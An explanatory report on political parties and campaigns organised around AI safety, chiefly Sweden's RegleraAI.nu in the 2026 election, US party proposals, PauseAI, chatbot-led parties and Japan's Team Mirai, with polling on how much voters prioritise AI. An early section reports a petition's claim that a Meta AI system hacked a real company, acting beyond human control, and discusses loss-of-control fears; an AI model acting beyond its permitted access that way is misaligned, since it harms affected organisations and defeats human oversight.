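# Political parties organised around AI safety: votes, seats and coalitions

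## What an AI safety party is and why some people want one

An AI safety party is a political party that stands in elections mainly to reduce the risk of advanced artificial intelligence causing catastrophic harm, including through humans losing control of it. Few such parties exist. One, RegleraAI.nu (Swedish for "regulate AI now"), campaigned in Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026. Most people who worry about these risks have worked in other ways. They publish research, brief officials, sign open letters and march, and in the United States some pay for advertising that supports candidates from the two big parties.

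The phrase "AI party" can also refer to a group whose aims are quite different from halting AI development. A group of that name entered the same Swedish election with a chatbot as its leader. The chatbot imitates the voice of Olof Palme, the prime minister who died in 1986. According to Flamman's *AI-parti ställer upp i valet* (2026), artists made it partly to recall Sweden's socialist past and partly to ask how democratic AI is.

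### The fears and the laws

The main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in every field. Nobody yet has a method that guarantees which goals such a system would have, or a sure way to switch it off. The founders of RegleraAI.nu argue that humans dominate the Earth because they are the cleverest species on it, and that they would lose that position to a cleverer machine. If the machine's aims differed from theirs, humans could do little about it. AI companies also already use AI to write much of their code, and if each generation of systems helps to build a better one, governments may have little time to react.

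Advocates also fear deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or engineered viruses, and an economy in which a few companies hold most of the wealth because their AI systems do most of the work. They disagree about the odds of human extinction. Many experts put the chance that future AI causes it at around one in ten, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the problem for more than twenty years, expects everyone to die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Recent incidents have made the fear more concrete. *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!*, WeMove Europe's August 2026 petition to the European Union, opens with the news that a Meta AI system had hacked a real company, which it describes as the third case in a few weeks of a system acting beyond human control.

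The laws that advocates want vary a good deal in strength. The mildest would require the leading developers, often called frontier labs, to assess and reduce the dangers of their most capable models. California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already contain duties of this kind that cover loss of control. WeMove Europe wants to go further and make companies prove that their most powerful systems are safe before building or releasing them, and to make companies legally liable for the harm those systems cause.

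Others want governments to be able to slow AI down if necessary. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to do this, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The strongest demand is for a ban on building superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published a call for such a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and under control and the public clearly backs building it. More than 130,000 people have signed the call, by RegleraAI.nu's count.

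A pause would have to be international, since a lab that stopped alone would fall behind. Most of the leading labs are American and their nearest rivals are Chinese, so a party in Stockholm or Brussels cannot pass a law that would bind them. If it wants a pause, it is mostly offering voters a foreign policy, because what it can do is make its government press Washington and Beijing for one.

### What a party can do that a campaign group cannot

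A campaign group can persuade a minister or hold a large protest, but other people make the decision. A party stands in elections, so citizens can express a concern through their votes, which every politician counts. If it wins seats, its members vote on laws, sit on committees and question ministers. Where no party has a majority, it can also trade its votes for policy when others are trying to form a government.

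In December 2026, *Bred samlingsregering mot AI-hoten* ("A broad unity government against the AI threats"; Hådén, 2026) called for Sweden's party blocs to cooperate to meet the threat from AI. Göran Hådén belongs to PauseAI Sweden, a campaign group, so he could only appeal for cooperation, whereas a party with a dozen seats in a closely divided parliament could have made it a condition of its support.

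How many votes it takes to reach that position depends on the electoral system. In a proportional system, parties receive seats roughly in line with their share of the vote, but they usually have to pass an electoral threshold, the minimum share needed to win any seats. In a parliament of 100 seats with a threshold of 4 per cent, a party with 6 per cent of the vote would hold about six seats and a party with 3 per cent would hold none. In a winner-take-all system, such as the one for the US House of Representatives, each district elects one member, the candidate with the most votes. A party with 6 per cent of the vote in every district would win no seats. Its candidates may even be what Americans call spoilers, who draw votes away from the larger party closest to their own and so help the side they like least.

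A single-issue party campaigns on one question and takes few or no positions on others. RegleraAI.nu calls itself one. A niche party stresses issues that its larger rivals neglect, but it may have a full programme, as most green parties now do. Advocates disagree about whether an AI safety party could remain a single-issue party for long.

Research on elections also often uses the term salience, which means how much an issue weighs in a voter's choice, as distinct from which side the voter takes. Someone may sincerely tell a pollster that AI companies need strict rules and then vote on taxes. A poll that finds 70 per cent in favour of regulation measures which side people take, but an AI safety party depends on people caring enough about the issue to vote on it.

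### Where the idea came from

The idea took shape on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people discuss the risks of AI. People there suggested running candidates before anyone argued for a party. In *AI risk US presidental candidate*, a contributor proposed that the community run someone for US president in 2024, expecting the candidate to lose but hoping that the other candidates would have to engage with the subject. One commenter already worried that voters would come to associate AI safety with a single party.

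By March 2025 that election had passed and people were talking about 2028. Richardson (2025), in *2028 Should Not Be AI Safety's First Foray Into Politics*, liked the idea of a presidential candidate who shared a platform with candidates for Congress, ideally from both parties, but did not think it especially likely to work. Richardson expected AI to transform the world before 2033, which made the president elected in 2028 the one who mattered, and argued that the first big test of political support "should not be the one time it has to work". Politicians know who their base is, which voters might swing, which messages fail and on which issues the public trusts them. Advocates of AI safety knew almost none of this about themselves, and Richardson doubted that they could learn it without running a campaign. Richardson thought the 2026 midterms looked like a good place to start.

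The test took place, but without a new party. AI-focused super PACs, including both the industry's and those of advocates of regulation, spent $72.3 million on the midterms, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on US elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Many candidates who favoured regulation won, but *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cautions that nobody can tell how strongly AI affected the congressional results. Some of Richardson's questions are now partly answered for people who work inside the existing parties, but they remain open for a separate party, at least in the United States.

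### Kuperman's case for a US party

*The Case for An AI Safety Political Party in the US* (Kuperman, 2025), published in September 2025, makes the fullest argument for founding such a party. It argues that comprehensive support from the US government would make developers substantially more likely to build and deploy advanced AI responsibly, that the government was doing little and had plenty of room to do more, and that a party would be a comparatively cheap way to increase that support, with a reasonable chance of success.

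An early commenter, Seth Herd, objected to the word "success", since no third party was likely to put anyone in the Senate in time. In the revised version, *The Case for a Pro-AI-Safety Political Party in the US*, Kuperman claims a reasonable chance of "substantially influencing governmental action". Kuperman also changed the proposed party from one centred on AI safety to a centrist one that would give perhaps 10 to 25 per cent of its time to AI and take moderate positions on everything else, because voters would not take a party that spoke only about AI seriously. In the terms above, Kuperman moved from something close to a single-issue party to a niche party.

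The first claim rests on competition between AI companies. Whoever first builds AI that speeds up AI research may gain a lead that nobody can close, so a company that slows down for safety risks losing that lead to a less careful rival. Only a government can slow them all at once. A government can also spend far more on safety research than companies can. Kuperman imagines $100 billion a year, which is less than 15 per cent of US defence spending. The main evidence for the second claim is the Trump administration's 2025 plan for AI, which opens with accelerating innovation and gives about two paragraphs of its 28 pages to making AI systems understandable and controllable.

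The argument depends mostly on the third claim, for which the evidence is mixed. Kuperman cites campaigns that lost but still changed something. Ross Perot, who ran for president in the 1990s, never won, yet the Republicans later courted his voters and took up some of his themes. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. averaged about 5 per cent in the polls in 2024, withdrew in favour of Donald Trump and became health secretary. Both men had influence, but they also had advantages that a new party would lack: Perot was a billionaire, and Kennedy had one of the best-known names in American politics.

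Kuperman uses spending records for presidential campaigns between 2004 and 2024 to calculate what each campaign paid per percentage point of the national vote. At the average of about $18 million a point, adjusted for inflation, winning 5 per cent in 2028 would cost $90 million. It would cost about $20 million at the rate paid by Jill Stein, the Green candidate in 2024. At the rate paid by the Libertarian Chase Oliver, 10 per cent would cost $12 million. That last figure deserves little trust, because Oliver won less than half of one per cent, and in Kuperman's own data the campaigns that spent more in total also paid more for each point. The first few hundred thousand votes are cheap because they come from people who were already looking for an alternative, and the next ten million would cost more per vote.

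Kuperman accepts that such a party could act as a spoiler and wants to use that as leverage. The party might threaten to run, then stand aside in swing states for a major candidate who made concessions. This could work only if enough voters would follow the party's advice, which again depends on how much they care about AI safety.

Kuperman's 2026 follow-up, *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, gave a better reason for electoral pressure of some kind: popular policies can go unenacted for decades when no politician fears losing a seat over them. Majorities of Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, and a plurality has wanted to end the Cuba embargo since 1999, yet federal law still forbade marijuana and the embargo was still in place. By then, however, Kuperman had returned to promoting a candidate instead of a party. *Draft Moskovitz* urges Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder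 of Facebook and a longstanding supporter of AI safety, to run for president. One reader answered with a thought experiment in which a 1 per cent chance of electing the ideal president is worth less than a 10 per cent chance of persuading whoever wins. The same objection applies to a party, unless running also makes the winner easier to persuade, as Kuperman believes it does.

### PauseAI and the case for a mass movement

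PauseAI, an international campaign network that Joep Meindertsma started in 2023, wants to stay non-partisan, but its leaders argue that AI safety needs the support of ordinary voters. They describe a hypothetical member of the European Parliament who receives an excellent briefing on AI risk, believes it, and does nothing, because acting would mean fighting a growing industry and none of her constituents has ever written to her about the subject. If hundreds of them had been writing for six months, she could act on the same briefing. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of that parliament, agreed with the group and asked for more public support.

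A pause, on this account, needs five things:

- a visible public mandate
- agreement among experts and officials that pausing is right
- political will in several major powers
- a treaty design that is ready to use
- an organisation able to turn a sudden shock into action

PauseAI's leaders think that a movement can supply the first, the third and the last, and that somebody has to build it before the shock comes because there will be no time afterwards. They made this case in an appeal for funds, and by their own figures the movement is still small. The London march that they describe as the largest AI safety protest to date drew about 300 people, though they had spent less than $600,000 in three years across more than fifteen countries.

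Some people in the field don't want a popular movement. The commentator Anton Leicht, whose view appears in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, thinks that the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular movement could squander both. He warns that, to grow, the movement would have to take up data centres and child safety, and might stop campaigning about extinction. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. Both could be right. McCoy gives a good reason to organise, even if the movement's demands end up changing as Leicht warns.

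A party would both strengthen and complicate PauseAI's argument. Votes would show politicians more clearly than anything else how many people care about AI safety. But a movement wants allies in every party, and a new party would run against those allies in elections.

### From concern to policy

Such a party must meet the same four conditions to turn public worry into law, whoever founds it. People who are concerned about AI must care enough to vote on it. Their votes must be numerous enough, under a suitable electoral system, to win seats. Those seats must matter to someone trying to assemble a majority, or the party has nothing to bargain with. Whatever the party wins must then become policy in a country with some influence over the companies that build AI, or over the governments that could restrain them. Perot's example suggests that a party can skip the middle steps, because a larger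 party that fears losing votes may adopt the newcomer's demand before the newcomer has won a seat.

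## The parties that have campaigned on AI so far

Of the parties that have campaigned on AI, RegleraAI.nu comes closest to being an AI safety party in the full sense. Its website opened with a warning that the 2026 parliamentary election could be Sweden's last, because the United States and China were racing towards superintelligence and experts thought this could end humanity within a few years. Just below, the party admitted that this sounded crazy, then gave its reasons as questions and answers.

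### What RegleraAI.nu wanted

The party's main demand was a global pause. It wanted Sweden to press the United States and China, directly and through the EU, for an agreement between governments to ban the development of superintelligence and halt the race to build more capable systems. Sweden would invite other countries to talks and try to persuade them to apply pressure too. People could keep using existing AI, which the party thought could do a lot of good.

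It also wanted a national AI safety institute, like those in the United States and Britain, where Sweden could gather its experts and help test new systems. This was the only demand that the Swedish parliament could have met by itself, so it was the easiest for a party with a few seats to bargain for.

The party included jobs and inequality among its reasons but made no demands about them. Its website cited a warning from the AI company Anthropic that half of all jobs for new graduates could disappear within five years, but the party proposed no tax, benefit or labour law in response. That is consistent for a single-issue party, but voters who worried more about their jobs than about extinction had little reason to support it.

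Three people led the party. Its founder, Axel Wennström, is an AI safety engineer in San Francisco. Olle Häggström is a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers, a technical university in Gothenburg, and has written about the dangers of AI for years. Hugo Eberhard develops algorithms and has won the International Mathematical Olympiad. On its website, the party lists no political experience for any of them and says it has no ties to existing parties.

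### A campaign of a few weeks

RegleraAI.nu gives no founding date, but most of its public campaign seems to have taken place in the last weeks before the vote. Parties had to give notice by 14 August that they would take part, and 165 did so for the parliamentary election, according to *Fler anmälda partier än någonsin deltar i årets val* (2026), a press release from the Swedish Election Authority (Valmyndigheten). Including the regional and local elections, the total was 416 parties, a record. A new party therefore had to make itself known among more than 150 parties without seats in parliament.

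It also had to get its ballot papers to the voters. Swedes vote with printed papers that carry a party's name, and election officials lay out those of the established parties. A new party has to pay for its own and bring them to the polling places. Voters who cannot find a party's paper may write its name on a blank one, but they have to know the name. Henrik Alexandersson describes this problem in *Är det bortkastat att rösta på småpartier?* ("Is voting for small parties a waste?", 2026). He stood for the Classical Liberal Party, which was too small to get its papers to enough polling places, and his candidacies for the Swedish and European parliaments brought in a couple of thousand votes.

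RegleraAI.nu asked for volunteers to distribute papers, using a sign-up form linked from its website. It is unclear how many signed up. The job was large for a little-known party, because a country with more than eight million eligible voters has thousands of polling places.

The party's best publicity came on 30 August, two weeks before election day, when the national newspaper Svenska Dagbladet ran an article whose headline translates as "The professor starts an AI party: 'Bizarre'". The professor was Häggström, who was delighted by the attention but corrected the facts in a blog post the same day, *Det nya enfrågepartiet med inriktning på att avvärja AI-apokalypsen* ("The new single-issue party aimed at averting the AI apocalypse") (Häggström, 2026). He explained that Wennström had founded the party and done most of the work, while he himself had joined some internal discussions and agreed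 to stand second on its list. He thought it understandable that many of his blog's readers had never heard of the party, although he had been warning about AI for years.

By then early voting had already begun. In Sweden it opens eighteen days before election day, so in 2026 it began on 26 August, and more than half of all votes were cast early. Some people who might have liked the party had voted before they could read about it.

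Häggström had also raised the idea of a pause on Swedish Radio, which gave three Saturday programmes to AI during the campaign. Carl Heath (2026), who was in the studio with a question of his own, recounts in *Då är loppet redan kört* ("Then the race is already run") that Häggström put the idea to the eight parties in parliament on 22 August. Heath describes him as an academic who had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause and who puts the risk of a disaster for humanity in double figures. The established parties sat on the panel and RegleraAI.nu did not, so Häggström reached a national audience as an expert, which he could probably have done without a party.

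In the last of the programmes, Erik Slottner, the minister responsible for digitalisation, said it would be naive to think a single Swedish minister could influence China's government. This objection applies to the central part of the party's platform. RegleraAI.nu had a partial answer, which was that many countries should apply pressure together, but its website did not explain why the American or Chinese government would give way.

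### The result

Valmyndigheten's *Results of the 2026 elections to the Riksdag* (2026), a summary of the final count, groups RegleraAI.nu with all the other parties that won no seats. Together they took 1.58 per cent, or roughly 108,000 of the 6.8 million votes. The summary does not give a separate figure for RegleraAI.nu.

Most of those votes went to the far right. Tobias Hübinette, a researcher who follows Swedish far-right politics, added up the results of the small far-right parties after the final count. In *SD tappade runt 80 000 röster och fyra mandat* ("The Sweden Democrats lost around 80,000 votes and four seats"), Hübinette (2026) puts their total at about 80,000 votes, about 80 per cent of the vote for small parties, and 1.35 per cent of all votes. These figures do not quite agree, and depending on which is right, all other small parties together received somewhere between 16,000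 and 28,000 votes.

If RegleraAI.nu had won all of these votes, its share would have been about 0.4 per cent, a tenth of the 4 per cent it needed to enter parliament. Its real share was almost certainly far lower, because it had well over a hundred rivals for the same votes.

The result is limited evidence of Swedish opinion on AI, because voters had only a few weeks to hear of the party, agree with it, find its ballot paper and accept that it would win no seats. A low vote could mean that hardly anyone cares enough about AI to vote on it, or that hardly anyone got as far as considering the party. A second attempt with a year of preparation would be a better test.

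### Is a vote for a tiny party worth casting?

Häggström acknowledged that the party was unlikely to win seats. He told readers to ask themselves whether preventing an AI catastrophe mattered more to them than schools, crime, taxes and everything else in the campaign and, if so, whether voting for RegleraAI.nu was a smart way to act on that. He thought that anyone who had followed his writing should easily say yes to the first question, but he found the second harder. If the party fell below the threshold for seats, he wrote, a vote for it would work more like a signature on a petition asking Sweden to seek an international agreement, and he had no decisive argument that this was a good use of a vote.

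People give up nothing by signing a petition, whereas each voter has only one vote in the parliamentary election, so 10,000 votes would be stronger evidence of how much people care than 10,000 signatures. But a petition shows its total on the first page, while the votes for RegleraAI.nu were included in a row labelled "other parties". A politician who did look up the number might take it as proof that the issue was safe to ignore.

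The four parties behind the outgoing government won 173 seats and the four in opposition won 176, with about 50,000 votes separating the two sides. Anyone who preferred one side also gave up a say in a very close contest by voting for RegleraAI.nu. But in a parliament this evenly split, even a few seats would have given the party real bargaining power.

Hübinette thinks that small far-right parties helped the opposition to win in 2026, even without winning seats, by taking so many votes from the Sweden Democrats, the large nationalist party that had backed the government. His figures make this less certain than he suggests, because the small parties had already won 0.77 per cent in 2022, and their gain of about 40,000 votes in 2026 was somewhat less than the gap between the two sides. Still, a large party has good reason to notice losses of that size. RegleraAI.nu came nowhere near causing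 such losses, and nobody knows which of the large parties its voters would otherwise have chosen.

After the election, Swedish campaigners kept arguing outside parliament for a pause. Hådén announced on 4 December that PauseAI Sweden planned demonstrations for the next day.

Advocates in Australia had already campaigned on AI safety in the 2025 federal election without founding a party. They published an open letter from experts and a scorecard showing where each electorate's candidates stood on two demands: an Australian AI safety institute and an AI law with binding rules for high-risk systems. Voters could also use their website to write to candidates who had not yet answered. *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign* argued that the timing was good because forecasts gave about a 40 per cent chance that neither side would win a majority, in which case a few members of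 parliament could have demanded a lot.

That did not happen, because Labor won easily. Its government still announced an AI safety institute in November 2025, but the national AI plan that followed in December left out the binding rules. The scorecard probably doesn't deserve credit for the institute, which Australia had already promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. But the campaigners got every candidate they reached to consider a specific demand, without asking anyone to give up a vote for it.

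### Ansvarsfull intelligens i politiken

Another small Swedish party, Ansvarsfull intelligens i politiken ("Responsible Intelligence in Politics"), treated AI as a welfare issue. Four days before the election, its leader, Johan Kärrman, published a newspaper article titled *AI är vår tids största välfärdsfråga* ("AI is the greatest welfare question of our time"). Kärrman (2026) describes AI as neither a saviour nor an enemy. He argues that people have to decide what to use it for and who should benefit, and that politicians were thinking too small about both.

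Kärrman's politics differed from RegleraAI.nu's, though both parties worried about who would profit from AI. Kärrman assumed AI would keep developing and asked how Swedes should share the gains. RegleraAI.nu wanted the development of more powerful systems to stop because it thought they might leave nobody alive to share any gains. By the definition used here, only RegleraAI.nu was an AI safety party.

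The welfare approach has practical advantages. The Swedish parliament controls taxes, benefits and public services, so a party that campaigns on them can promise things it could help deliver. Voters also argue about these subjects already. Heath noticed that politicians in the radio debates were similarly livelier on familiar subjects and grew quieter when a question was specific to AI.

However, every established party in Sweden has a welfare policy and could add a chapter on AI to it, so Kärrman's party had less to set it apart. It won no seats either, and its votes are counted under "other parties" with those of RegleraAI.nu. Together the two received at most 28,000 votes, which makes it hard to argue that a milder message brought a breakthrough.

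### Parties with a chatbot at the front

Sweden also had AI-partiet, an artists' project led by a chatbot imitating Olof Palme. The party stood for parliament and in local elections in Malmö and the surrounding region. The chatbot ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude, instructed with Palme's speeches and writings, and a voice-cloning company supplied its voice. Flamman tested it and found that it could not count the letter "o" in its own name. Emma Bexell, one of the artists, admitted that it often contradicted itself from one day to the next.

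The humans on the party's board made the decisions, although they said the synthetic Palme set the direction. Their politics were those of the old left. They wanted the public to own the infrastructure behind AI, and one board member, Filip Rahim Hansson, suggested that the state could nationalise it. He also wondered what would happen if an association with an artificial chairman won seats. The party gained one candidate by accident when a local politician in the northern town of Bollnäs, who said he hardly knew what AI was, clicked on the wrong name in the election authority's system. Officials corrected the mistake before the party heard of it.

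Bexell had helped to start an AI party in Finland in 2017, and the Swedish group is in touch with similar projects in Australia and Denmark. The Danish project, the Synthetic Party, was founded in 2022. Its founders trained a chatbot called Leader Lars on the programmes of Danish fringe parties. They hoped to represent the roughly one in five Danes who do not vote, but did not collect enough signatures to stand in that year's general election. In Britain the businessman Steve Endacott won 179 votes when he stood for parliament in Brighton in 2024 as "AI Steve", an avatar that answered voters' questions and was meant to pass their views on to him.

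None of these projects aimed to prevent a catastrophe, so their poor results are weak evidence of how a party with that aim would do. The projects do make it slightly harder for such a party to be taken seriously, because someone who has read about a dead prime minister running for office as a chatbot may well assume that the next AI party in the news is also a joke.

### Team Mirai in Japan

The most successful party associated with AI is Japanese, and its founder, Takahiro Anno, is enthusiastic about the technology. Anno, an AI engineer and science fiction writer, ran for governor of Tokyo in July 2024 as an almost unknown independent. He put his manifesto on a code-sharing website so that anyone could suggest changes, and an AI version of him answered thousands of voters' questions online. He came fifth with about 155,000 votes.

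In May 2025 Anno founded Team Mirai ("Team Future"). Two months later the party won 2.6 per cent of the vote in Japan's upper house election, and Anno took its single seat. In February 2026 it won almost 7 per cent of the vote and eleven seats in the lower house.

The party wants to use software to make politics more open and the state more efficient. Once it had a seat and the public funding that came with it, it hired engineers to build tools, including one that explains bills in plain language and another that shows how the party spends its money. It uses AI to sort large numbers of citizens' comments into a form politicians can read and answer. It also wants Japan to invest more in new technology, such as self-driving vehicles.

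By 2026 Team Mirai also had positions on ordinary economic questions. Most of its rivals were promising to cut the consumption tax, Japan's sales tax, but Team Mirai opposed a cut and said that lowering working people's social insurance contributions should come first. It also proposed lower income tax for parents, depending on how many children they had.

Team Mirai's support was strongest in and around Tokyo. Some voters may have liked the way it consulted the public, while others may have wanted lower insurance contributions, or a party that seemed competent and did not spend its time attacking its rivals. None of these reasons required an opinion on whether AI is dangerous, and the party said little in its campaign about stopping superintelligence. Its 7 per cent therefore does not show how many people would vote for an AI safety party, in Japan or elsewhere.

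Team Mirai's rise shows that technical people without a political background can build a party quickly and that voters will take them seriously. It also lends some support to Kuperman's view that a party needs a programme broader than AI. Team Mirai more than doubled its vote share in seven months while taking positions on taxes and families, whereas RegleraAI.nu deliberately took no position on such issues.

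Anno had also lost one election before he founded the party. He used that campaign to become known, find volunteers and try out his methods, much as Richardson had urged AI safety advocates in the United States to do before 2028. RegleraAI.nu, by contrast, entered a national election without an earlier campaign to learn from.

Electoral rules explain some of the difference. Japan fills part of each house by proportional representation without a threshold like Sweden's, so 2.6 per cent of the vote was enough to put Anno in parliament. He could then show voters what his party did before asking for their support again. In Sweden, the same share would have kept him out of parliament for another four years.

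## How voters rank AI against other issues

An AI safety party needs voters who care enough about AI to choose a party because of it, and polls can make such voters seem more common than they are. In September 2026 the news outlet Politico asked more than 2,000 American adults to imagine that they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Sixty-two per cent said they would stop and hope that other labs did the same, including 55 per cent of Republicans and 66 per cent of Democrats. Wilkins (2026) concluded from this, in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, that a candidate opposed to AI would crush one in favour of it in a presidential election.

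The poll measured whether people would stop the imaginary project, not how much the issue matters to them, so it does not show how many would vote for an AI safety party. Most of those who would stop the project already have a party and would need a strong reason to leave it.

### From agreement to votes

A short calculation with made-up but plausible numbers shows how support shrinks on the way to the ballot box. Suppose that 60 per cent of voters want stricter rules for AI, that 5 per cent of those people rank AI above every other issue, and that 30 per cent of that smaller group would leave their usual party over it. An AI safety party would then win

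0.60 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.009,

or 0.9 per cent of the vote. In Sweden in 2026 that would have been about 61,000 votes, more than twice as many as RegleraAI.nu and all the other small parties outside the far right received together.

Doubling any of the three numbers would double the party's vote, but the share who rank AI first has the most room to grow because it starts so low. The party would win only 1.5 per cent if every voter wanted stricter rules, and 3 per cent if everyone who wanted stricter rules and ranked AI first were willing to switch. Each extra percentage point in the share who rank AI first adds 0.18 points to the party's vote, compared with 0.03 for an extra point of willingness to switch and 0.015 for an extra point of support for stricter rules. To reach Sweden's 4 per cent threshold by raising that share alone, the party would need about 22 per cent of those who support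 stricter rules to rank AI first, equal to about 13 per cent of all voters.

So a campaign gains least by persuading more people to favour regulation. It would do better to convince people who already favour it that AI matters more than the issues they voted on last time.

The calculation omits people who vote for a party without ranking its main issue first, because they like its leader or are tired of the other parties. Team Mirai in Japan probably gained many votes this way. The calculation also doesn't account for people who would agree with the whole programme but never hear of the party. The 30 per cent is a guess, and it would fall if voters expected the party to miss the threshold.

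Political scientists call the minority who care intensely about a subject its issue public. Philip Converse introduced the idea in a 1964 essay, where he argued that most citizens have no coherent political ideology but many follow one or two subjects closely. Jon Krosnick, a psychologist at Stanford, has measured the American issue public for global warming as the share of adults who call the subject extremely important to them personally. That share rose from about 9 per cent in 1997 to 25 per cent in 2020, while the large majority who believed that the world was warming hardly changed in size. Many advocates of AI safety think they have less time than the two decades or more that this growth took.

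### How pollsters measure salience

The oldest method is to ask people to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. Interviewers or coders then sort the answers into categories. An issue scores well only if many respondents think of it unprompted and consider it more important than any other.

Survey answers depend a good deal on the question's format. In July 2026 the Pew Research Center asked a sample of Americans which one issue they would most like to hear congressional candidates talk about, and randomly assigned them to one of two formats (*American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey*, 2026). Of the 1,793 people asked to answer in their own words, 27 per cent named something economic, 4 per cent named healthcare and 2 per cent named technology or AI. Another 27 per cent gave no answer or did not know. The other 1,761 people chose from a list of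 five subjects, with a space for anything else. Of these, 47 per cent picked the economy and 19 per cent healthcare. AI was not on the list, and too few people wrote it in for Pew to report it separately.

Nearly five times as many people chose healthcare from the list as named it in the open question, because people who had not thought of it recognised it when they saw it. The same would probably happen to AI if pollsters listed it, so the open question may underrate issues that people care about but do not immediately think of. The 2 per cent who named AI were also only about 35 people, far too few to show what such voters wanted from candidates or whether they feared AI or were excited by it.

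Christopher Wlezien's *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005) raised the more basic objection that the usual question confuses whether an issue is important with whether it is a problem. The economy matters to voters in good years and bad, but they name it far more often when it is doing badly. Wlezien found that much of the change in answers over time reflected how bad conditions were, so it could not be read as a change in how much people cared.

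This criticism matters a lot for AI safety because someone may think that keeping control of AI is vital but not call it the most important problem facing the country today, since the catastrophe has not happened. They might give AI more weight when voting than the poll suggests. But they could also decide that immediate problems, such as paying the rent, come first, in which case the poll would be a fair guide.

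Pollsters can also ask about each issue separately. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 per cent of adults in the same July survey were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, far more than the 2 per cent from the open question. Slightly more were very concerned about the price of electricity (54 per cent) and petrol (56 per cent), and larger majorities about healthcare, food and housing. Fewer (44 per cent) were very concerned about people being unable to find work. These ratings are useful for comparing items on the same list, but because respondents could be very concerned about every item, they cannot show which worries voters would prioritise if they had to choose.

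Choice experiments try to measure how much issues matter to voters relative to one another. In *A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate*, Chris Hanretty, Benjamin Lauderdale and Nick Vivyan (2020) asked British respondents for their positions on 34 issues, then asked them to choose between alternatives that departed from those positions in different ways. If people accept a tax policy they dislike to keep the immigration policy they want, immigration matters more to them. By combining many such choices, the researchers could estimate how much each issue matters without asking respondents to rate its importance.

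The British voters in the experiment gave considerable weight to the death penalty, which Parliament abolished decades ago and the main parties do not argue about. An open question would hardly have picked this up. The method therefore suits AI, which parties in most countries have barely begun to contest, and a group considering an AI safety party could learn more from one such experiment than from another poll on support for regulation. It would have to treat the result as an upper limit on AI's effect on votes, though, because the experiment shows every respondent the issue and makes it as easy to notice as taxes. A real campaign does neither, and real ballot papers name parties to which many voters have been loyal for years.

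### Where AI stood in 2026

Several American pollsters asked about AI before and after the November midterms. For its *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), Navigator Research asked likely voters in closely fought districts to choose one top priority for Congress. An October poll for NBC News asked for the most important issue facing the country. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes how commentators used that poll to argue that voters did not much care about data centres, the large computing facilities where companies train and run AI. After the vote, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their choice. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, gave the result at an event covered in Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). The table shows these results alongside Pew's figures and the November exit poll.

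| What people had to do | Who answered, in 2026 | Share for AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one issue for candidates to discuss | 1,793 adults, July | 2% (technology or AI) | Pew Research Center |
| Choose one top priority for Congress | 1,500 likely voters in battleground districts, May | 1% | Navigator Research |
| Give the most important issue facing the country | Voters, October | 3% (AI data centres) | Reason |
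| Say what drove their vote | Voters, after the election | 1% | Mills |
| Rate their concern about AI's role in the economy | 3,554 adults, July | 49% "very concerned" | Daniller and colleagues |
| Say how big a factor it was in their vote | Voters, November exit poll | 56% "crucial" or "major" | Gage |

Between 1 and 3 per cent of people picked AI or data centres whenever they had to choose one issue, but about half said AI mattered a great deal when they could rate any number of issues as important. The low figures are more useful to a new party because each voter has only one vote.

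The single-choice figures also fit the illustrative chain fairly well. Multiplying 60 per cent support by the 5 per cent of supporters who rank AI first gives 3 per cent of the electorate, which matches the highest single-choice figure. If 2 per cent of the electorate ranked AI first and 30 per cent of them were willing to switch, the party would win 0.6 per cent. If only 1 per cent ranked AI first, it would win 0.3 per cent. Even if the 3 per cent in NBC's poll all voted for a new party, it would miss a 4 per cent threshold.

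AI was also not among the leading issues when voters could choose several. In *The Receipts*, Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026) asked 3,000 midterm voters for the five issues that had most affected their vote for Congress. Sixty per cent included inflation and the cost of living, 39 per cent jobs and the economy, and 34 per cent healthcare. Pensions and healthcare for the elderly, corruption, and immigration followed at 30 to 33 per cent each.

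### Jobs, children, data centres and loss of control

When a poll lists AI as a single issue, it groups together voters with little in common. Those who choose it might include a graduate who cannot find work, a parent worried about chatbots, a farmer whose neighbour wants to sell land for a data centre, and someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. They would want different laws, and only the last is a natural supporter of a party like RegleraAI.nu.

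Worry about losing jobs to AI is widespread and seems to be strongest among the young. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in several states, heard it from young union members in Michigan, some of whom feared spending years learning a trade and going into debt only for AI to take the work. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, heard similar fears from students there who were already skilled programmers. But people who lose a job, or expect to, are likely to tell a pollster that their main concern is jobs. Xu and colleagues found that 47 per cent of younger voters put jobs and the economy among their top five issues, against 27 per cent of those over 65. Some of that concern could be about AI without being counted as such.

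None of the rankings in the table lists children's safety separately. Politicians often start with it because hardly anyone opposes protecting children. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, said he understood starting there but thought there was too little time to regulate AI one issue at a time.

Opinion changed most sharply on data centres. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 42 per cent in December 2025 to 63 per cent the following July. Support fell by only six points, so most of the increase seems to have come from people who had been neutral or undecided. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a May Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their own community.

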